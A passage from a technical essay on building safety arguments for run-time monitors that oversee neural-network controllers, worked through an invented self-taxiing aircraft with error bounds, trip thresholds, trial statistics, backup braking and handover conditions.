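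For every proposed leaf claim, it helps to ask what evidence the team could obtain. Suppose they had only a few runs with badly trained networks, like those that Cofer presents. SCSC describes how to work upwards from existing evidence, starting with the claim it supports directly, which here would be "in these runs, with these defects, the monitors intervened and the aircraft stayed safe". That claim is useful, but much weaker than a bound of 1.5 metres in all permitted conditions. More runs of the same sort would close the gap slowly. A few weeks of comparing estimates with surveyed positions would do more, even if the network behaved perfectly throughout, because the bound is a claim about the monitor.

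SCSC says that a lack of evidence to support a claim is a frequent problem, and that more often than not some evidence exists but does not quite cover the claim. If a search for more evidence fails, the people writing the argument have to weaken the claim to fit what they have, then go back up the argument and check every claim that depended on it.

If the accuracy trials took place only in daylight, the leaf claim and the detection claim must both be limited to daylight. The proof requires all its premises to hold under the same conditions, so the top claim now covers daylight only. C2 has to exclude night, and somebody has to make sure the crew cannot engage the system after dark.

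Changing the design can sometimes preserve the top claim. If the trials support an error bound of 2.5 metres instead of 1.5, the team can lower the maximum threshold from 6.0 to 5.0 metres and keep the 10-metre limit. Ordinary taxiing could then produce readings of up to 4.5 metres, which leaves only half a metre in which to set the threshold. If the bound were 3 metres, lowering the threshold would not be enough, and the team would need another change, perhaps a shorter delay, a lower taxiing speed or a wider taxiway.

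## Evidence that the monitor detects danger in time

So far the detection claim for the taxiing aircraft covers only the accuracy of the monitor's estimate and its response to the trip threshold. The monitor could do well in tests of both and the aircraft could still leave the taxiway, because the monitor might track the wrong point on the aircraft, its readings might arrive late, or an attacker might broadcast false satellite signals. A fuller argument has five leaf claims.

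| Leaf claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The monitored condition covers the hazard. | Hazard analysis, and a derivation that links the monitored value to the 10-metre limit |
| The estimate's error stays within its stated bound. | Trials against a surveyed track in all permitted conditions, and an analysis of rare large errors |
| The alarm comes early enough. | Worst-case timing from the sensor's measurement to the trip signal, on the aircraft's own computer |
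| The code implements the condition. | A proof about the code, or review and testing at the level the hazard calls for |
| The inputs are trustworthy. | Analysis of how each sensor can fail or come under attack, and tests that feed in bad data |

The first claim needs evidence because the monitor may not measure the position of the point in the top claim, which is midway between the main wheels. Suppose the satellite antenna sits near the tail, 15 metres behind that point. When the aircraft points 6 degrees outwards, that point is 15 × sin 6°, or about 1.6 metres, further out than the antenna. This difference alone exceeds the 1.5 metres allowed for error. Accuracy trials would miss the problem if they compared the antenna's estimated position with its surveyed position, but a short derivation from the measured point to the claimed one would expose it.

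### Four things a monitor can watch

Cofer sorts run-time monitors by what they watch: the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, or the state of the whole system.

An input monitor looks for conditions in which the network performs badly, such as low sun or an image unlike those in the training data. It can raise an alarm before the network makes a mistake. However, it gives no warning when the network misreads an ordinary image. Fenn and colleagues consider monitors for such cases difficult to specify, because nobody knows about the problem inputs beforehand.

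Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to illustrate three gaps in what a system can handle. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside its intended operating conditions. It may also meet a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images, or a sign that was in the training data but that the network never learned. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, assign a different monitor to each gap. An operating-domain monitor checks stated conditions such as position and weather. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. For the sign the network never learned, they propose an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, which checks the network's internal state or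 outputs for evidence of failure.

Monitors of internal state check for activity patterns that have accompanied past errors. They can catch some failures on ordinary images, but their rules are about neuron values, so an engineer cannot derive them from a 10-metre limit. Dario and colleagues call such rules opaque and uninformative from the standpoint of system safety.

Output monitors are easier to understand. If the network's estimate of the centreline jumps 5 metres between two frames, something is wrong, because the aircraft can't have moved that far. Smooth errors are harder to catch. If the network keeps reporting an offset of zero while the aircraft drifts away, its outputs pass every check for bounds and jumps. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) describes a way to tie output checks more closely to safety, with an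 autonomous aeroplane as the case study. The method replaces the network with a simple abstraction, uses a model checker to work out how the outputs must behave for the system to be safe, and deploys the resulting conditions as monitors.

The fourth kind of monitor, the system-state monitor, is the only one that measures the aircraft's offset from the centreline, which is the quantity in the top claim. It can detect a dangerous network failure whether the cause is a shadow, a software fault or an attack, since any failure that endangers the aircraft must eventually move it away from the centreline. Its sensors have some error, and it reacts later than a good input monitor would, because the aircraft has to start drifting first. But the trip threshold can allow for both, as the calculation of 6.0 metres did. No similar calculation leads from "this image looks ordinary" to "the aircraft is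 within 7.5 metres of the centreline". The detection claim therefore has to rest on the system-state monitor, and the others can at most add earlier warnings.

### How the taxiing system chooses an estimate

Three of the four monitors in the Collins demonstration measure the system's state, and each estimates the offset in its own way.

- The satellite monitor takes the aircraft's velocity from GPS and adds up the sideways movement over time. The system prefers this estimate.
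- The vision monitor finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or when the GPS error is larger than the vision error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it only when both of the others are unavailable.

The satellite and inertial monitors calculate movement, so they need a starting position. The vision monitor's estimate resets the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

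The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Unlike the others, it is used after the system has slowed or halted the aircraft, to help decide whether the network can resume.

Cofer presents the three estimates under the heading of maximizing availability, which describes their benefit well. The selector uses one estimate at a time, so a second monitor keeps the aircraft moving when the first drops out but does not catch the first monitor's mistakes. If the satellite estimate is wrong and its stated error is small, the selector will keep using it even while the vision monitor shows the aircraft drifting off the centreline.

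The stated errors therefore need as much evidence as the estimates do, because a monitor that understates its error will be selected too often. The resets are another weakness. An error in the vision estimate passes into the satellite estimate at the next reset, and from there into the inertial estimate if GPS then fails. An argument based on having three diverse monitors has to account for this path.

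### A threshold that depends on the error

The error bound changes when the system moves from one monitor to another, so a single fixed threshold won't do. On the invented aircraft, the true offset must be below 7.5 metres at any reading that does not trip. If *ê* is the estimated offset and *e* is the current error bound, the monitor must trip whenever

$$|\hat{e}| + e \ge 7.5 \text{ metres.}$$

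With an error of 1.5 metres, this gives the familiar threshold of 6.0 metres.

Now suppose that the aircraft passes a large hangar that blocks the satellite signals, on a stretch where standing water hides the paint. The inertial monitor takes over with the 1.5-metre error it inherited, and its error grows by 0.1 metres per second. After 20 seconds the bound is 1.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.5 metres, and the threshold has fallen to

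$$10 - 3.5 - 0.5 - 2 = 4.0 \text{ metres.}$$

If the designers had left the threshold at 6.0 metres, the monitor could have read just under 6.0 when the aircraft was actually at 9.5. The aircraft would have reached 10.0 metres by the time the backup had control and stopped at 12.0, which is 2 metres beyond the limit.

The lower threshold keeps the aircraft safe but makes needless stops more likely. After 20 seconds, a good run could produce a reading of 5.5 metres. The error reaches 2.75 metres after only 12.5 seconds, and at that point the range of useful thresholds disappears. Cofer points out that slowing the aircraft shortens its stopping distance and gives the monitor's uncertainty time to decrease. Slowing down helps if a better estimate is about to return. But while the aircraft is still beside the hangar, it also makes the aircraft rely for longer on an estimate that is getting worse.

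It is optimistic to assume that an inertial monitor's error grows steadily. A small constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*², which grows at an increasing rate. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the added error is 2 metres after 20 seconds, as in the example, but 8 metres after 40 seconds, whereas steady growth would give 4. The team cannot distinguish the two patterns from the final error of a 20-second trial, so it should test for at least as long as the system may rely on the inertial estimate and record how the error grows during each trial.

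A bound is also a much stronger statement than an accuracy figure. Suppose the satellite estimate is within 0.6 metres of the truth 95% of the time. If its errors followed a bell curve, they would exceed 1.5 metres in only about one reading in a million. But real sensors have rare faults, such as a signal reflecting off a building, that a bell curve fitted to everyday readings does not predict. For satellite-guided approaches down to 200 feet, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore has one requirement for 95th-percentile accuracy and another for the probability of hazardously misleading information. The taxiing team needs the kind of evidence that would meet the second requirement.

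### Late warnings, false signals and small bugs

A Honeywell engineer told AINonline, in *monitors watch smartview lower minimums* (2013), that a satellite takes 6.2 seconds to warn a receiver about a bad signal, but that the company could allow at most 2 seconds for a Category II landing approach, which is flown in poor visibility. Honeywell added a monitor that compares the GPS position with one from inertial sensors, which do not depend on the satellites.

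A wait of 6.2 seconds would also be too long for the invented taxiing aircraft. If a bad signal hid its drift for that long, the aircraft could move 6.2 metres sideways before the warning, another 0.5 metres during the normal delay and 2 metres while stopping. With the 1.5-metre estimation error, the total is 10.2 metres, so the aircraft could exceed the limit even if the threshold were zero.

Smaller delays also matter. A reading that is 0.3 seconds old describes where the aircraft was, and at the maximum drift it may have moved 0.3 metres since. Averaging the last second of readings makes the estimate smoother but puts it about half a second behind. The team can count these delays in the error bound or in the total delay *D*, as long as they appear somewhere. The team can easily leave them out of both when one group tests the sensor and another tests the software.

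False inputs can be far worse than noisy ones. Some receivers use correction messages to improve their accuracy. *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, from Inside GNSS, calculates that an attacker who forged just two types of correction could produce errors of 530 to 675 metres in the measured distance to a satellite. ASTM's trusted input manager should easily reject a position that jumps across the airport. A forger who moves the position by 10 centimetres a second is harder to catch because each step looks plausible. Detecting this requires comparing the position with a source the forger does not control, such as the inertial sensors or the painted line.

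*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a simulated taxiing test in which an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second without a safety filter broke its safety limits after an attacker slightly altered its observations. A vision monitor that shares the network's camera might receive the same altered image.

A monitor's inputs include stored data. Honeywell's engineer said that the runway database in the flight management system lacked the integrity to monitor itself, so the company compared it with an independent database. The taxiing aircraft also depends on a stored chart. If the chart shows the centreline 3 metres from its painted position, the calculated offset will be 3 metres wrong even if the satellite position is perfect.

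The code is the easiest of the five claims to support, because the trip condition fits on one line. Even one line can be wrong:

`if abs(offset) + error >= 7.5 then trip`

Suppose a failed sensor produces "not a number", the special value that computers use for an undefined result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether "not a number" is greater than or equal to 7.5 comes out false. The monitor then never trips, although it has lost all knowledge of the aircraft's position. Turning the test round fixes this:

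`unless abs(offset) + error < 7.5, trip`

The monitor now trips unless there is positive evidence that it shouldn't. The difference will show up in a proof only if the specification covers invalid numbers, and in a test only if someone includes one as an input.

### What a run of successful trials can support

Let *p* be the probability that the monitor misses a dangerous drift. If *n* trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some value *p*₀, the team needs enough clean trials to make that chance at most 5% when *p* = *p*₀:

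$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 2,995 trials without a miss, or roughly 4,740 trials if the monitor misses once. A claim of less than 1 in a million needs about 3 million trials without a miss, which at ten minutes each would take 57 years of continuous testing.

A trial here is a drift that should make the monitor trip. Hours in which the network keeps to the centreline provide no evidence of how often the monitor misses a drift, however many the team records. The team can test a system-state monitor without a bad network, because a driver can deliberately steer the aircraft away from the centreline dozens of times a day, and the monitor should react as if the network had done it.

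The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but sensor inputs arrive one by one and are correlated in time, as Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. At 20 frames per second, a camera delivers 2,995 frames in two and a half minutes. These frames show the same pavement in the same light, so if the vision monitor can read one, it can probably read the next. A successful run of that length may therefore be closer to one independent trial than to 2,995.

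Dario and colleagues had the same problem with images of runways. They found pictures of any one runway too similar to divide at random between training and validation, so they divided the runways instead, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of 5 others for validation. Their main test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways. If a monitor made no mistakes on that test set and all the images were independent, the result would support a miss rate below about 1 in 740. If success or failure depended entirely on the runway, there would be only 79 trials, and the same result would support a miss rate below about 1 in 27. The limit that the test actually supports lies somewhere between the two, and the cautious choice for an assurance case is 1 in 27.

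More trials will not help if they differ from the situations in which the monitor has to work. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A new control policy can take the aircraft to places that are not in the data, or the perception errors can change even in the same place, perhaps because of a new camera or a wet surface.

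A safety monitor's test data will almost certainly be thinnest where its decisions matter most. If the team collects data while a good driver keeps the aircraft on the centreline, nearly every reading comes from within 2 metres of it, but the monitor's decisions matter at around 6 metres. Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the error probabilities separately for each state of the system, so that the states the aircraft visited most often don't dominate the estimates. They put a confidence interval around each probability to allow for limited data, then design for the worst values inside the intervals.

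This is sound but requires a great deal of data. A taxiing case study in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's offset and heading into 15 combined states. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 in all 15 states simultaneously, a team would need about 5,700 trials without a miss in each state, or about 85,500 in total. Confidence intervals do not fully solve the second problem either, since an interval computed from dry-pavement data does not apply to rain.

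### Why two monitors are not a thousand times better than one

A team that cannot run 3 million trials may hope to avoid them by adding a second monitor. Suppose that either monitor can trip the switch, unlike in the Collins design, and that each misses 1 dangerous drift in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both monitors would miss 1 dangerous drift in a million, and a few thousand trials of each would seem to be enough.

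Suppose instead that 10% of each monitor's misses have a cause that defeats both. The probability that both miss is then

$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. The second monitor has made the system ten times better, not a thousand times. Almost all of the remaining risk is in the shared causes, so further work on the separate weaknesses of either monitor would achieve next to nothing. Even if only 1 miss in 1,000 had a shared cause, the pair would miss about 2 drifts in a million.

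The 10% is invented, and a real figure is hard to get. If each monitor misses 1 drift in 1,000, a team would need 100,000 drifts to see about 100 misses by one monitor, and perhaps 10 of those would be shared with the other. Engineers therefore have to look for causes of shared misses in the design. In a taxiing aircraft, these might include a common power supply, resets that copy one estimate into another, a wrong chart, or fog that hides the centreline while a faulty satellite signal goes unnoticed. Engineers should assume that some causes remain even after they remove the ones they can find. Testing the two monitors together avoids having to assume what share of misses they have in common, but it takes about 30,000 trials with no shared miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the pair.

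### The objection that the monitor is as hard to verify as the network

All of this assumes that the monitor is simple enough for conventional verification. Cofer doubts that this is true in general, and so do Fenn and colleagues. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice would set three requirements for a level A architecture: the network would still have to reach level C, the monitor would have to detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and no network failure could be allowed to disable the monitor. They think that isolating the components might meet the third requirement, but they find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two.

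They add that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. A monitor for the operating conditions looks more conventional, but it needs a complete definition of those conditions, which may not exist for a camera looking at the world. In discussing a related design, they describe a circular problem in which the system needs assured perception to assure its perception, because working out the aircraft's situation is itself a perception problem.

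The best approach is to monitor the state of the system, such as the aircraft's position. The monitor then needs to detect only the network failures that move the aircraft too far from the centreline. If the network misreads shadows but the aircraft stays near the centreline, the error does no harm. The trip condition is one line of code, and engineers can check the position estimate against a surveyed track without a theory of how the network processes images.

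Independent sensors make this possible, though Fenn and colleagues also report an objection to them. Advocates of a rival architecture argue that the monitor should use the main system's sensors, because the main system will surely have better perception. They seem right about the quality of perception, but their argument is less persuasive because the monitor has an easier task. The network has to steer within 2 metres of the centreline, while the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is within 7.5 metres. A cruder sensor can do that, and it won't fail because of the same shadow.

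A team can also narrow the operating conditions until a simple monitor is good enough, for example by permitting automatic taxiing only where satellite reception is reliable. The team then needs a way to check that those conditions hold. Dario and colleagues define the conditions for a landing aircraft as a marked runway, a position within a specified approach cone, an unobstructed view, and clear daylight without bad weather. Their operating-domain monitor checks only the cone, because their dataset records positions and angles but not weather or lighting. Fog would violate the stated conditions without triggering the monitor. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the cone.

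These replies seem to meet the objection when the task is keeping an aircraft near a centreline, at least where satellite signals are good. They are much weaker for obstacles, because the aircraft's position gives no information about a fuel truck or a person ahead.

### How good are learned monitors?

Koutsoukos tested a learned monitor on nearly that problem, using airport images from Boeing. His team trained it on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles and calibrated it on another 5,841. The test set had 3,249 images of these classes and 1,135 images of people, a class that was not in the training or calibration data.

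The method measures how strange an image is. One network produces several reconstructions of the image, and a second maps each reconstruction to a point. The further that point lies from the centre of the training data, the stranger the image. The monitor then computes a *p*-value, the fraction of calibration images that were at least as strange. A single small *p*-value could be chance, so the monitor combines *N* of them into one number:

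$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon$$

*M* stays small for ordinary *p*-values and grows very quickly when many of them are small. Ten *p*-values of 0.5 give an *M* of about 0.2, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. The monitor raises an alarm when the logarithm of *M* passes a threshold.

The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, which means that, given one random image of a person and one of a familiar object, the monitor would rank the person as more unusual about 85% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but far short of a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The correlation between successive video frames is a problem here too. If the monitor computes one *p*-value from each frame, *M* keeps rising even when nothing is unusual, so Koutsoukos restricts the calculation to a short sliding window.

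Another approach is to learn when the network is likely to fail, as Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) did for TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. They ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by skipping the next 5 time steps and checking whether the aircraft stayed near the centreline in at least 8 of the following 10. They looked ahead because an alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. From these data they learned a decision tree, which a person can read as a series of simple questions, and they weighted the learning to favour false alarms over misses.

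Torfah and colleagues gave the monitor the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position as inputs. They deliberately left out the camera, since a monitor that used it might fail along with the network. The monitor, a decision tree, learned to raise alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which matched the known problem with shadows. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no input for skid marks. After they added one, the monitor learned to hand over control after 10 time steps on a stretch with skid marks.

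People could build this monitor without understanding the network, and they could inspect its rules. But it learned about skid marks only because people noticed the failures and supplied the missing input. The 500 simulations also left many conditions untested. Torfah and colleagues' example of how to divide up the conditions has 16 periods of the day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain and 8 starting positions. That makes 3,072 combinations even without the skid marks, so 500 runs could cover at most one in six. On a real aircraft, the monitor would also need a reliable way to locate the skid marks, perhaps with a map or another camera.

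More recent work has focused on combining monitors and on guarantees. Dario and colleagues put three monitors around a runway detector. The first checks the approach cone. The second measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and rejects images with extreme values, for example those beyond the 1% level in the training data. The third compares the detector's internal values with those from correct detections. To test the last two, they made 33,180 degraded images by altering each of the 2,212 test images in 15 ways, with fog, blur, noise and changes of brightness at three strengths. They judge every monitor by how much danger it removes, how much it leaves, and how often it makes the system unavailable.

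Those measures are better than checking whether an image was unusual, because a detector may handle an unusual image well. With this design, an alarm from a single frame is a poor reason to brake. If each of the four image checks rejected 1% of ordinary images, together they could reject up to 4%. At 20 frames per second, that would be almost one false alarm every second. The system would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which adds to the total delay.

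Scarbro and Mangal offer a guarantee instead of a detection score. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over the aircraft's true state that fits the observations so far. It permits an action only if the action has at least a chosen probability of being acceptable under every one of those distributions. In simulations of four tasks, including TaxiNet, this approach and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with the full guarantee needed too much computation for the largest models, and the less demanding version that could handle them lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the learned intervals, so the evidence about matching conditions is still necessary.

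Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues' *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (2026) describes a monitor that learns which of several AI controllers suits the current conditions. It improved safety and performance in two simulated driving scenarios compared with methods that ignore context. Even when the monitor chooses well, however, an unverified controller is still in charge, so the system would need a separate backup to support an assurance case.

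In the taxiing argument, a learned monitor can safely trip the switch in addition to the system-state monitor without meeting any of the five leaf claims, provided it can never prevent or delay a trip. The induction proof allows extra handovers because the aircraft is still in a recoverable state when they happen, so a poor learned monitor would cause unnecessary stops but no additional missed drifts. The confidence monitor in the Collins system needs more care because it helps to decide when the network can resume. If its approval alone were enough, a wrong answer could return control to the network while the aircraft is too close to the edge, so the system must also check the offset before the network drives again.

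## Evidence that the intervention keeps the system safe

When the monitor trips, the taxiing aircraft's safety depends on the switch and the brakes. The induction proof holds only if the brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds and then stop the aircraft within 2 metres of further drift. It also assumes that the network never regains control, which would end every automatic taxi at the first alarm. A usable system must be able to return control to the network, so the argument about intervention has four leaf claims.

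| Leaf claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The switch acts on every alarm within its deadline. | Proof of the switch logic, worst-case timing on the aircraft's own computer, and fault injection, in which testers deliberately break a part |
| The backup is available and does what its design requires. | Conventional review and testing, a check before each taxi, and fault injection |
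| The backup succeeds from every state in which the switch may call on it. | Reachability analysis, simulation, and braking trials on the worst permitted surfaces |
| Returning control is safe. | Proof of the condition for returning control, and simulation of repeated handovers |

Flight tests can add support for all four claims, but each flight covers only a few of the states in which an alarm could occur.

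### Getting the brakes on in time

A proof like the one Collins produced for its switch, the contingency manager, can show that every alarm leads to a braking command. It does not show how long the computer takes to issue the command or the brakes take to respond, so timing needs separate evidence.

Suppose the invented aircraft's monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the software needs up to 0.1 seconds to turn an alarm into a braking command, and the brakes need up to 0.3 seconds to take hold. Together these use up the whole 0.5 seconds. If the computer is too busy to take one reading, the delay grows to 0.6 seconds. With the threshold at 6.0 metres, the aircraft could then be 8.1 metres out when the brakes take hold and 10.1 metres out when it stops. The team therefore needs the worst-case response time rather than the average, from an analysis of the slowest path through the code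 and from measurements with the computer under its heaviest load.

Engineers can look for failures like this before they build anything. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A run-time assurance module corrects any command that would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its airspace. A separate monitor checks limits on speed, angle of attack and similar values. If the wingman crosses one, a control selector gives control to a safety pilot on board.

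The analysis starts from a diagram of the components and the signals between them. For each signal, the analysts consider four ways it could cause harm: a component sends it when it should not, fails to send it, sends it too early or too late, or keeps sending it for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each of these could happen and write a requirement to prevent it. Several of the results apply to almost any switch and backup:

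- The module's correction could arrive late because the calculation overruns its time slot, or because the module and the selector fall out of step. The calculation must therefore fit into part of the slot, and both components must use the same clock.
- The module could send a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. A command of 300 feet per second, which is 178 knots, would then become 300 knots.
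- The module could send nothing at all. The selector must then default to the safety pilot.
- Somebody could turn the module off and then on again when the wingman is already too close to the lead aircraft. The cockpit interface must check for this and warn the crew first.

A proof of the switching logic alone could miss all of these. The last one breaks the induction proof's condition that the complex function takes control only from a state far enough inside the recoverable set.

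Hazard analysis identifies claims that need evidence but does not provide it. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work, and many of those requirements rely on the safety pilot. For example, the module has no information about jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, so the pilot has to notice if a correction takes the wingman into it. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another solution.

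### A backup that works when called on

A backup that is seldom used can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the link between the switch and the brakes develops a hidden fault once in 10,000 hours on average, and mechanics check it every 100 hours. A fault then stays hidden for about 50 hours on average, so the backup is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If the system tests the link before every hour of taxiing, the figure falls to 0.005%.

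The brakes must also be strong enough. Reachability analysis computes every state that the aircraft could get into under braking, from every permitted starting state, and checks that all of them lie in the safe set. For an aircraft that rolls in a straight line, this comes down to one formula. If the aircraft points away from the centreline at an angle θ, travels at speed *v* and slows at a steady rate *a*, then before stopping it moves sideways by

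$$\frac{v^2}{2a}\,\sin\theta.$$

An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second, at about 6 degrees to the centreline (sin θ = 0.1), with braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, rolls 20 metres before stopping and drifts 2 metres sideways. If slush cuts the braking by a third, it rolls 30 metres and drifts 3 metres. It is then recoverable only up to 7 metres from the centreline, so the team must lower the threshold by a metre or exclude slush from the permitted conditions.

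The formula can also guide testing. The drift is largest at the highest speed and the widest angle on the slipperiest permitted surface, so ten stops in those conditions are stronger evidence than hundreds at walking pace on a dry taxiway. But the formula assumes a straight path. If the nosewheel is still turned when the brakes take hold, the path curves and the angle can grow. Either the backup must then straighten the nosewheel as well, or the analysis must include the curve.

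Flight tests can show that a system can switch to its backup without showing that the backup succeeds. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe NASA's tests of automatic responses to hazards on an eight-rotor drone. The drone had a commercial autopilot, which they treated as unproven. In 61 flights, the run-time assurance system only recorded the response it would have commanded. In another 54, it could command the autopilot. The test range was empty, so the team added virtual buildings and crowds.

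The system could command three responses: an immediate landing if navigation failed or the battery ran low, a flight to an assigned landing place if the pilot's radio link failed, and a hover if an obstacle was within 50 feet. Over crowds, it selected one of the two landing responses based on how likely the drone was to lose control and how many people a crash could hurt. When several alarms came at once, the immediate landing had the highest priority and the hover the lowest. A further check confirmed that the autopilot could carry out the selected response. A hover, for instance, requires working navigation.

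On one flight, the drone was over a dense virtual crowd in a narrow corridor between two virtual buildings. The system was meant to hover when near buildings and land immediately when over a crowd. Landing had priority, so it started a descent. The pilot took control again within seconds, so the test showed that the system chose the command its priorities required, but not whether the drone could have landed there without hitting a building or a person. Ancel and colleagues explain that they did not aim to evaluate the autopilot after the change of mode, and that testing with virtual hazards was not full validation.

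The flights are also limited as evidence because all three responses were modes of the same commercial autopilot that the system was monitoring, so an autopilot failure could have disabled the backup too. Ancel and colleagues note that a full design would include an independent, highly assured controller for that case. Their results are good evidence about detection, priorities and handover on this drone, but weak evidence about whether a trusted backup would succeed. The timing would not carry over to the taxiing aircraft either, because the system could take up to a second between outputs, and that wait alone would be twice the aircraft's total delay.

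### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

The Collins contingency manager has three commands. NORMAL lets the aircraft taxi at its usual speed, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. The choice depends on where the aircraft is and where it would stop.

Stopping keeps the aircraft on the pavement, but on an active runway it leaves it in the path of other aircraft. A collision there would not violate the invented top claim, which limits only the sideways offset. The team therefore needs a separate argument that the control tower will learn of the stop in time to keep other aircraft away. Stopping is harder in the air, where a hovering drone uses up its battery and an aeroplane cannot stop at all.

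SLOW can avoid some of these stops. Take the invented aircraft after 20 seconds beside the hangar, with an estimation error of 3.5 metres. Its threshold had fallen to 4.0 metres, although good taxiing could produce readings of up to 5.5 metres. Suppose it now halves its speed to 5 metres per second. If it points in the same direction, it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1, so it moves 0.25 metres during the delay. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the drift while stopping falls to a quarter, from 2 metres to 0.5. The threshold can rise to

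$$10 - 3.5 - 0.25 - 0.5 = 5.75 \text{ metres.}$$

Good taxiing now stays below the threshold, so the aircraft can keep moving.

The higher threshold is safe only once the aircraft has slowed down, which takes 2 seconds at the braking rate assumed above. The monitor must therefore calculate the threshold from the measured speed, not the speed the switch has commanded. Otherwise, if the brakes failed to respond to SLOW, the threshold would be 1.75 metres too high.

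SLOW helps less while the inertial monitor's error is still growing. At half speed, a useful threshold exists for 21.25 seconds instead of 12.5, but the aircraft covers only 106 metres in that time instead of 125. If the hangar is 120 metres long, the aircraft can get past it at full speed but may stop needlessly at half speed. The team would have to work out the best speed for each place where the satellite signal drops out.

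Cofer lists more time for the network to improve its estimate as a benefit of SLOW, so the network apparently keeps steering in that mode. In the argument, SLOW therefore limits the complex function rather than handing control to the backup. The switching condition must still hold, using the figures for the lower speed.

### Giving control back

False alarms do no harm in the induction proof, but real handovers sometimes fail, so a false alarm can add risk. If one handover in 10,000 fails dangerously, one false alarm an hour adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour. That is a hundred times the one-in-a-million allowance for each of the five main claims in the earlier example. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers set acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed detections.

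False alarms can also come in rapid succession. Suppose the aircraft is rolling 6 metres from the centreline, so that its readings vary between 4.5 and 7.5 metres, and the network regains control whenever a reading is below 6.0. The brakes could go on and off several times a second. This is still safe in the proof, because any reading below 6.0 confirms that the true offset is below 7.5 metres. On a real aircraft, the rapid switching would wear out the brakes and use them in a way that the braking trials probably did not cover.

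The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for returning control lower than the threshold for taking it away. The gap should be at least as large as the difference that noise can cause between two readings from the same place. If each reading can be off by up to 1.5 metres in either direction, that difference can reach 3 metres, so a monitor that trips at 6.0 metres should return control at 3.0 metres or less. The aircraft then has to move further out before the monitor can trip again.

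Braking cannot bring the aircraft back towards the centreline. If it stops 8 metres out, the monitor will never read less than 6.5 metres, and somebody will have to steer the aircraft back. Automatic return is more useful when the aircraft was close to the line all along and stopped only because its position estimate had become too uncertain.

The condition for returning control to the complex function also needs a proof. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) extends NASA's machine-checked framework to cover it. The complex function may run under condition *M*. The paper adds a condition *N* for the backup, and control can return once *N* is false. The engineer has to prove that *M* is true whenever *N* is false. A separate rule covers whether the backup can restore *M*, but it establishes only that some run does so, not that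 every run does.

One of their examples is a drone that meets another drone head-on, perhaps in a street between tall buildings. The backup accelerates sideways at a rate *A* until the drones are a distance *D* apart, which takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. Each drone flies at up to $V_{max}$, and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds. Before the drones pass, the complex function may keep control only while the gap between them is greater than

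$$D + 2V_{max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

With invented values of 50 metres for *D*, 4 metres per second squared for *A*, 10 metres per second for $V_{max}$ and 0.5 seconds for τ, the backup takes over at a gap of 160 metres. It returns control once the other drone is more than 50 metres behind. These two conditions are so far apart that small position errors cannot make control switch back and forth.

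Their geofence example has no such gap. The complex function flies the aircraft inside a circle. If the aircraft enters a band around the circle, the backup turns it back towards the centre. The band must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus two turning radii. The proof shows that the aircraft never crosses the band's outer edge, but control can return to the complex function as soon as the aircraft is back inside the circle. A faulty complex function could therefore fly it straight out into the band again any number of times, which would be safe in the sense that the proof covers but uncomfortable for a passenger.

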